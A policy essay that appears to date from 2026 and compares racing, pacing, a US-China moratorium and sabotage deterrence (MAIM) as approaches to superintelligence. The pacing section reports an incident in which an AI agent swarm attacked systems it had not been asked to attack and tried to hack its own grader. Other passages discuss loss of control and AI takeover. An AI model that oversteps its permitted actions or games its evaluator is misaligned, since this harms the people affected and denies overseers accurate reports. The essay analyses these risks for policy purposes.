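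Critics also argue that racing provokes the behaviour it is meant to guard against. The Action Plan opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A Chinese official who reads that has a reason to speed up, whatever American officials intend. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. In a November 2026 debate, the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how soon superintelligence might arrive but agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if the world may need a treaty, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

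Advocates of speed can answer that China has its own economic and military reasons to develop AI, and would do so even if Washington showed restraint. The Chinese experts in Qi's article lend this some support, since they regard American calls to slow down and American calls to press on as two versions of the same effort to contain China. If Beijing shares that view, restraint might earn little goodwill. But the slowdown those experts had in mind was a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which Qi describes as geared toward safeguarding the American lead. Their view is therefore little evidence of how China would respond to an offer that wasn't meant to keep it behind.

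### Bargaining from strength

Bessent sees speed and diplomacy as compatible. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), he told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that America therefore had to keep its lead. The White House makes the related argument that foreign companies that build on American technology would adopt American standards.

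The argument for bargaining from a lead assumes that a rival makes concessions when it is behind, and that the leader is willing to offer something in return. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, a lead could bring China to the negotiating table, but the talks could still fail if Washington's main condition was keeping that lead. Salib still wants the United States to bargain from strength, using the threat of trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides.

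Bessent can point to some results. By November 2026 the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and they planned to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China may have had other reasons to take part, and neither measure requires anyone to slow down. Both are evidence that rivals can cooperate on limited matters while competing. It is much less clear whether a lead would also help secure a slowdown, and in Roussel and colleagues' model a lead can either help or hinder one.

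### AI as a defence against AI

In November 2026 Bessent called the American labs' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer networks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The idea is that a stronger model can find weaknesses in software before a weaker one does, which gives the software's owners time to fix them before an attack.

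For this to work, the defenders need to get the better model early enough to use it, install the repairs, and prevent the model from being stolen. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks the labs should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano fears that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of a rapid takeoff, leaving the labs unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

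An advocate of speed might reply that companies can improve security while they develop new models, and the Action Plan directs defence and intelligence agencies to help them. But this works only if security improves faster than the models' value to thieves grows.

As a reason to refuse a joint slowdown, the defensive argument depends on the earlier claim that China would not keep its side of the bargain. Defenders need a better model than the attacker's, and a country could keep that advantage at a lower speed if its rival slowed down as well. The argument is stronger for attackers outside any agreement, such as criminals with open-weight models, because defenders would still need better tools against them.

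### What delay would cost

Part of the case for speed would hold even if the United States had no rival in China. The White House expects AI to help people make new drugs, discover materials and harness energy, and describes the result as an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once. If that is right, a delay would mean lower incomes and the deaths of people whom earlier cures would have saved.

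This argument assumes that the pace of frontier development determines when the benefits arrive. The White House's Action Plan contains evidence against that. It identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck to AI's full potential, and names healthcare as one of the slowest sectors. It also warns that AI's scientific predictions are of little use unless scientists can run more experiments. During a pause in frontier training, hospitals and laboratories could still catch up with the models they already have, so the first months might delay few benefits. But better models could themselves remove some of these obstacles, for example by running experiments or by fitting into old computer systems with less work, and a longer pause would hold back more of that progress.

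A simple calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. Suppose AI's benefits are the same every year, and a disaster would cost N years of them. Leaving the rival aside, a delay of T years is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than

$$\frac{T}{N}$$

For someone who cares only about the next 50 years, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk of disaster by more than two percentage points to be worthwhile. A disaster that killed many people would do harm beyond the loss of AI's benefits, so a smaller reduction would justify the delay.

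Thompson objects that people who fear a catastrophe often give future generations the same moral weight as the living, which makes almost any risk outweigh almost any benefit. This is a fair objection to some arguments for caution, but the calculation above leaves out future generations and still favours a year's delay if the delay modestly reduces the risk. The main disagreement is about whether a year's delay would reduce the risk that much.

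### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, mainly objects to how AI development would be slowed. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would require safety checks and a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies support because they keep competitors out. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

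He also objected to a proposed threshold for safety rules of 10²⁵ FLOPs, a measure of the total computation used to train a model. He put leading frontier models at about 10²⁷, 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This is a good argument for a higher threshold but a weak one against limiting the pace of frontier development, because a threshold close to 10²⁷ would exempt small developers and still cover the companies whose speed is in dispute. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have the opposite worry, that people can download small models and strip out their safeguards.

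Sacks had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. In *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing doesn't have to lead to regulatory capture.

A commercial motive doesn't settle whether a rule is a good one, either. Thompson believes that concern about safety does motivate the call for pacing. But he argues that the labs' models have improved faster than their businesses can adapt, so slower progress at the frontier would also give them time. He once expected the labs to earn their profits by combining a model with a *harness*, the software that lets it carry out tasks, but he has become less sure since Microsoft announced a harness that can switch between different companies' models. Opponents of a slowdown have interests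 too. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had come out against slowing down two days before the labs' September call.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why the labs, if they are sincere, need Washington's permission to slow down. The answer, in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, is that a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a competitor. Still, Sacks has a point about small steps, since according to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks without any law requiring it.

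### Denying the danger and accepting it

Some advocates of speed think the danger is small. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On this view, the shared risk from haste is close to zero, so even a modest advantage from coming first would justify acceleration. Strong evidence of danger ought to change the minds of people who hold this view.

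Others accept that the danger is real and still prefer speed. Bessent supports talks with China about shared risks, but in June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In the Action Plan, the White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood and proposes research to fix this, but it does not propose waiting for the results. The administration has not favoured speed in every case. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh. More evidence of danger may not change the minds of people in this group, because they expect China to build the same dangerous systems if America does not.

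Advocates of speed have more trouble with the objection that a lead is useless if nobody can control the system. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

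One reply to Christiano is that the problem is less urgent than he believes. Erdil gives only about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. Another is that AI systems may work out how to control their successors, as Christiano also hopes. A third is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and that an American lab would take more care than a Chinese one.

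Even if American labs would be more careful, safety work takes time, and a country can do it without falling behind only by using up some of its lead. A country six months ahead could spend three months on safety tests and still come first, but if it spent no time on them, its lead would not make the system any safer. Advocates of speed who accept the danger therefore need to explain when the leader should slow down, and why it would be willing to do so then if it is not willing now.

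## The case for slowing down, alone or by agreement

Some people who want slower AI development want American companies to keep improving their models but take more time over the riskiest stage, when AI starts to build its own successors, while the United States stays ahead of China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls this *pacing*. Others want a *moratorium*, in which the United States and China agree that nobody will build superintelligence until it is safe. Both count as a slowdown, so people can easily mistake support for one for support for the other.

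### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better AI. The end point of that process is *recursive self-improvement*, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic has not reached that point, but its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code is a loose measure of progress. METR's estimate is probably a better guide, and it puts the improvement of Anthropic's models at about twice the previous rate.

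In September, Amodei took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for a slowdown. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and progress this fast could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

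When activists called for a pause in 2023, Amodei argues, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares safety research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if researchers used it well. It would also give the public time to debate the technology. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

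Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in strict order. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their labs, much as supervisors work inside some banks. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that the plan does not mean halting training.

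Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed the call within hours, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Their support obliged them to do little, since the only specific commitment in the essay, the evaluators, was Anthropic's. President Trump objected to the idea.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

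At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a US law. Parekh describes how they would work for companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would have to assess the risks each time a frontier model entered training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block internal training as well as release.
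- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like that of employees.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it used a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept pace with their capabilities.

The power to block training matters because a company could otherwise keep a dangerous model off the market and still use it to build a more dangerous one.

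Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. During those two weeks, its staff may use a new model for safety and security work, but not to make later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only safe course is to stop.

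Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI would go through six more generations after recursive self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would then delay progress by at most 84 days, and by less if researchers kept working with the older model in the meantime. If each new model makes research 50% faster, a lab using the older model works at two thirds of the pace the new one would allow, so it loses only a third of the waiting time.

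| Wait after each new model | Most it could delay six generations | Delay if each model speeds up research by half |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days |

Under the assumption in the last column, even the 90-day wait gains only six months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from the other principles.

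These figures hold only while each generation of models takes longer to build than the wait. If a lab could build a new model every month, a 90-day wait would leave it with several finished models that it could not yet use for research, and the delay would grow. A fixed wait therefore slows development only a little now, but would slow it more late in a takeoff, when most of the new capability would arrive.

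The rule would be easy to evade without careful definitions. A company could improve its models in many small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also describe capability research as safety research, and the two overlap because people who understand a model better can often improve it.

### Amodei's terms for China

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping China short of chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wants a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. In November he welcomed the new US-China hotline for AI incidents and again called for tight export controls.

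These measures would make pacing possible from a position of strength. In its essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic credits export controls with helping to preserve the democracies' substantial lead in compute, and says the task now is largely not to squander it. If China has too few chips to catch up quickly, American labs can wait with less risk of losing their lead. But the same measures make cooperation harder. China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", and a deal that kept China behind would face Salib's objection.

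Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

But a week later, Amodei said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). Such a freeze would address only the first of his three reasons, since it would still delay AI's benefits. This suggests that falling behind China is his main concern.

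He warns against an American pause without China, but on the same day US Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed one. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that she called for an immediate pause on advanced model development and data centre construction, along with a halt to chip sales to China. The halt to chip sales would slow China's progress during the pause, but Chinese developers would still have the chips they already own and those that China makes. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. A bill of this kind would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

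### Could the companies hold to it?

Any lab could slow down at any time, but competition drove much of the recent progress, and the White House approves of that competition, as Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. In September Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company strong reasons to show fast growth. OpenAI then said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

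Anthropic's experience is weak evidence to the contrary. When it announced its 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks to its next model, its share price rose by about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh. Investors evidently did not think the steps would ruin the company, but this was only one morning's trading, and they may have liked the prospect of rules that would also slow Anthropic's competitors. A voluntary delay is also easiest to maintain when it is short. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days at every generation while its rivals did not could soon fall behind.

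Antitrust law is an obstacle to the obvious remedy, which is for the companies to slow down together. In the September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

US antitrust law lets a company restrict its own output but generally forbids competitors to agree on such a restriction. Several companies may slow down at the same time if each decides for itself, so public statements by several executives that they favour a slowdown are weak evidence of an illegal agreement. An explicit pact between the labs would be much easier to challenge in court, and its good purpose might not be a valid defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger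 public safety.

A law that imposed the same wait on every U.S. frontier company would solve both problems, because no company would fall behind its U.S. rivals by obeying and none would have to make an agreement with them. Companies may also lobby for such a law together. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's November plan to a voluntary pact, but it makes pacing depend on Congress and the president. The law would also leave Chinese companies free to continue at full speed.

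### The argument that racing defeats itself

Supporters of a moratorium see the race between the two countries as the main problem. People who argue for a race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to defeat its own purpose.

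They first argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons isn't at another's mercy.

A rival that saw such a leap coming would regard it as a threat to its existence and would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to escape this danger, and they find a problem with each. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The leader might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too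 large to hide. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, but that would mean the race is close and the leader cannot count on winning.

Even if the leader avoids a war, it would have a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces, and losing control of that system would threaten its own survival. The sudden leap that would make superintelligence decisive would also be the hardest kind of progress to control, and the race would have left less time to develop safeguards.

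Even if the system were fully under control, whoever directed it would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Because speed and secrecy would keep the public out of the decisions, the United States could lose the liberal democracy it had set out to protect, even if it won the race.

A state has to survive all three dangers to win in any useful sense. If, for illustration, it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all three would be only about 51%.

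Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma," in which each prefers mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. This is the coordination game in RAND's model. The argument supports a joint agreement much more strongly than a unilateral pause, because a state that is sure its rival will race may still prefer to race too.

The argument also does not apply to people who reject its assumptions. Many officials want a general technological lead, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue one without racing to superintelligence. The trap does not apply to advocates of speed who expect AI to strengthen a country gradually, through its factories and armed forces, because their case does not depend on a decisive breakthrough.

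The argument is weakest on enforcement. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI because it would be distinct and not integrated into the economy. That might be true of a secret government project. But in 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to ordinary customers and use similar models to build the next generation, so a ban would have to extend to commercial AI.

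### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a case against racing that needs fewer assumptions. They argue that a race would be dangerous even if superintelligence never gave anyone a decisive weapon, because states might act out of fear of such a weapon.

The simplest of their three risks is being overtaken. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could provoke China into racing. The argument therefore depends partly on how Chinese leaders see the race, which is hard to judge from outside.

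Their second risk is war. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might even let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system automated part of that decision. AI also makes military strength harder to judge, so two countries could each go to war believing they would win. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

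Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the political scientist James Fearon doubts whether even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. They answer that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a moratorium as a solution. Armies could keep automating their weapons with AI well short of superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence would remove only some of the causes of war that Rendall and colleagues describe.

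The third risk is loss of control, which has no close parallel in earlier arms races. A race encourages both sides to cut corners on safety and regulation. The winning state might hope to dominate all the others, but a superintelligence that escaped its control could become the dominant power instead.

Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to improve AI safety on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Their advice is compatible with much of Amodei's plan for American labs, but less so with his wish to hold back China's supply of chips, because Chinese officials already treat such restrictions as a hostile act.

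### What a moratorium would prohibit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how governments would enforce the ban.

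Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a treaty that tries to fill in those details. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted dangerous advances in AI but left people free to use today's safe applications. Members would restrict dangerous AI research and limit the computation used in any training run. They would check one another by tracking AI chips and verifying what their owners use them for.

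The limits on research are the most intrusive part of the proposal, but without them the limits on computation would become less effective over time. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, after five years a developer could reach that capability with about 3% of the original amount, and a training limit that was safe at first might no longer be safe. Limits on research would be harder to enforce, however, because governments can detect a large data centre much more easily than a new idea, and a researcher may not know in advance whether an idea is dangerous.

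A plan from July 2026 falls between this treaty and pacing. It calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence gradually, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Like the treaty, it needs China's agreement from the start. But it would let development continue, so governments would have to agree on a safe speed instead of on when to lift a ban. They would also have to keep to that speed for the whole period, while each step made the next one more tempting.

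### Does an agreement need trust?

Many observers doubt that Washington and Beijing could reach such an agreement. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Safety* that they expected little agreement on AI. The experts Fortune consulted also thought a slowdown unlikely, and Forlini (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* that both leaders seemed uninterested in the idea and perhaps hostile to it. The meeting produced the incident hotline but no agreement to slow down.

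Lack of trust and lack of interest are different obstacles, however. Inspections can help two governments that both fear superintelligence but distrust each other. They will not help if either government thinks the danger is small, because that government has no wish to slow down.

The replies to the objection about trust are fairly strong. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than goodwill. Each side needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Cooperation in RAND's coordination game depends on the same condition, and Scher and colleagues make verification central to their treaty for the same reason.

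Enforcement is harder, since no court can compel a superpower to comply with a treaty. If one country cheated, the other could resume its own development or restrict trade, but either response would work only if inspectors detected the cheating in time.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, made a more modest proposal before the September talks. It urged the two governments to share their concerns about loss of control and begin discussing how to moderate the pace, though it did not expect a treaty. Talking is a much smaller step than pausing, and it could reveal whether the other side takes the danger seriously. It could also mislead, because a government can express concern and keep racing.

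### Where pacing and a moratorium conflict

Supporters of both proposals think AI development is moving too fast, but they disagree about what an American lead is for. Amodei wants to use part of it for safety and keep the rest. Katzke and Futerman think that a state approaching decisive superiority invites attack. They give the example of Amodei's earlier call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which they think gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security.

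The two camps also disagree about whether anyone can make AI safe while continuing to make it more powerful. Amodei thinks so, and he needs new models to study their faults. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations is far too short. But a long moratorium would delay cures and other benefits, and a shorter slowdown might have been enough if Amodei is right.

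This conflict affects policy on export controls. For Amodei, the controls make it safer to wait, while someone who wants a treaty soon would see them as an obstacle to agreement or something to trade for one. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raises the related objection that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, rules that cover only democracies cannot contain them. Amodei could answer that democracies have to start somewhere, and that rules tested on American labs would give negotiators something to offer China, but this would work only if the American lead lasted longer than the negotiations.

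## The case for deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Pacing and a moratorium both depend on somebody agreeing to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of sabotage could restrain bids for AI dominance without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

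Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of such an attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope to turn it into a stable form of deterrence.

### How the deterrence would work

Suppose the United States were close to building superintelligence and China were not. If the Americans kept control of it, they might be able to overpower China's military. If they lost control, the AI could threaten China as much as the United States. China would therefore have a reason to disable the project even if it believed American promises about safety. The United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project. A government that expects its rival to sabotage its project has less to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

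Responses could range from covertly interfering with a training run to physically destroying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on an escalation ladder, so that mild measures come first and serve as a warning. They believe that MAIM already describes the great powers' position, and that policy can make it more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default. It would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and had the means to stop it.

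Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The others are nonproliferation, which would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Deterrence and nonproliferation conflict to some extent. Nonproliferation requires labs to guard their models closely, but deterrence works only while foreign governments can observe and disrupt the labs' work, and it would be hard to build defences that stopped criminals but not Chinese intelligence. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supporters of MAIM should not want labs to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Christiano, by contrast, calls for better security.

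### A cap on the sprint

MAIM would leave most AI development alone. Its supporters most want to deter recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this an *intelligence recursion*. Countries would give it up but could go on training models, selling them and competing for customers. The two governments would not have to negotiate a limit on the pace of development. In the compute model described earlier, capability rises fastest near the end, so a cap on recursive self-improvement could hold back a great deal of capability without slowing earlier development.

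AI-assisted research can gradually become autonomous, which complicates deterrence. METR tentatively estimates that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, although people still direct the work there. If AI's share keeps growing, a rival has to decide when the research has become autonomous. Delaney points out that the leader could use "salami-slicing" tactics, expanding its projects in steps too small to justify an attack.

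The cap would probably not last, either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better hardware and algorithms will make any such regime temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that it would be temporary, and hope to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

### Could a state carry out the threat?

The best-known criticism of MAIM is RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr restates the reason in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over data centres would be hard to believe.

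Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states do not need to destroy a whole industry to stop a frontier project. Such a project depends on very large data centres, which are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A lab could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would otherwise put into the race.

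This answers much of the objection about dispersed targets, because delaying one project takes far less force than destroying hundreds of sites. But as Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, attacks subtle enough to conceal may also do less damage, while attacks large enough to set a project back for years are more likely to start a war. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 shows that states will attack commercial computing in wartime. However, Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and neither of the countries it hit has nuclear weapons.

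Rehman and colleagues also doubted that even a credible threat would deter. A state that stops its own programme loses the programme, and so does a state whose rivals destroy it. Their point is easier to assess with two quantities. Let G be what a state gains from a successful sprint, compared with holding back. Let L be what it loses, again compared with holding back, if its rivals disable the project. The sprint is a bad bet if the probability of successful sabotage is above

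$$\frac{G}{G + L}$$

| What failure costs (L) | Probability of sabotage needed to deter a sprint |
|---|---|
| As much as success would gain | 50% |
| A quarter as much | 80% |
| A twentieth as much | 95% |
| Nothing | Even certain sabotage would not deter |

Rehman and colleagues think a state that races and is sabotaged ends up little worse off than one that holds back. They would be right if holding back meant giving up advanced AI. Under MAIM, a state that holds back gives up only the sprint to superintelligence, and it keeps the data centres and the business that an attack would have destroyed. But a government that expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would see far more to gain from success than to lose from sabotage, so only near-certain sabotage would deter it.

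Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less risky methods of research to avoid an attack. If it carried on through several rounds of mild sabotage, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of the more modest claim that threats would slow a sprint even where they failed to prevent it.

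The threat of sabotage would also restrain the two countries unequally. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own project to destroy its opponent's more valuable one. The leader would lose more from such an exchange, so an American threat to retaliate against Chinese data centres might not deter China. To deter an attack, Washington would have to threaten something worse, which would raise the risk of a wider war.

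### Knowing when to act

Rehman and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a state should attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an obvious trigger for a response. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly criticizes the proposed red lines as unclear and hard to monitor.

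Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they do have a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence can work even if the line is imprecise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the US power grid. Talks could make the lines for AI clearer over time. If talks failed, the other side would learn from a first, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

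The comparison with the power grid is a good reply to the demand for an exact threshold. It is less helpful on intelligence gathering, because everyone can see a blackout, whereas a recursion would take place inside a lab. Rehman and colleagues think neither side would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has begun a secret sprint. A government's intelligence agencies detect 90% of sprints, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About two thirds of their alarms would then be false. For 90% of alarms to be real, the agencies would have to cut false alarms to about 0.5% of the years without a sprint. This is an argument for starting with mild measures, since a mistake would do less harm, but also for never relying on severe ones.

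Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be just as dangerous in a race without MAIM. They propose measures such as checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. These might solve the problem, but they would require the two governments to cooperate. The minimal form of MAIM, which needs no treaty, would still rely on espionage.

Mazarr raises the objection that a state could reach superintelligence before its rivals attacked and use it to prevent the attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections give months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 years supports them. But a rival can respond only once it notices the sprint, and much of the capability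 may come at the end.

If a recursion turned out to be too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would move the red line to an earlier stage of research. That would give rivals more warning, but it would also forbid more of the work the labs do now, which would give the leading country a stronger reason to reject the line.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Rehman and colleagues were most worried that MAIM would cause the war it is supposed to prevent. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side would study the other's AI programme with near-paranoid intensity, knowing that it might have to act on ambiguous evidence.

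The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. Mazarr argues that the analogy gets the Cold War backwards. Peace rested on a *secure second strike*: enough of each side's weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. Neither could gain by attacking first, so a leader who received an unclear warning could afford to wait. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its only chance to act, so a standing threat to strike first creates the pressure to decide quickly that a secure second strike relieves.

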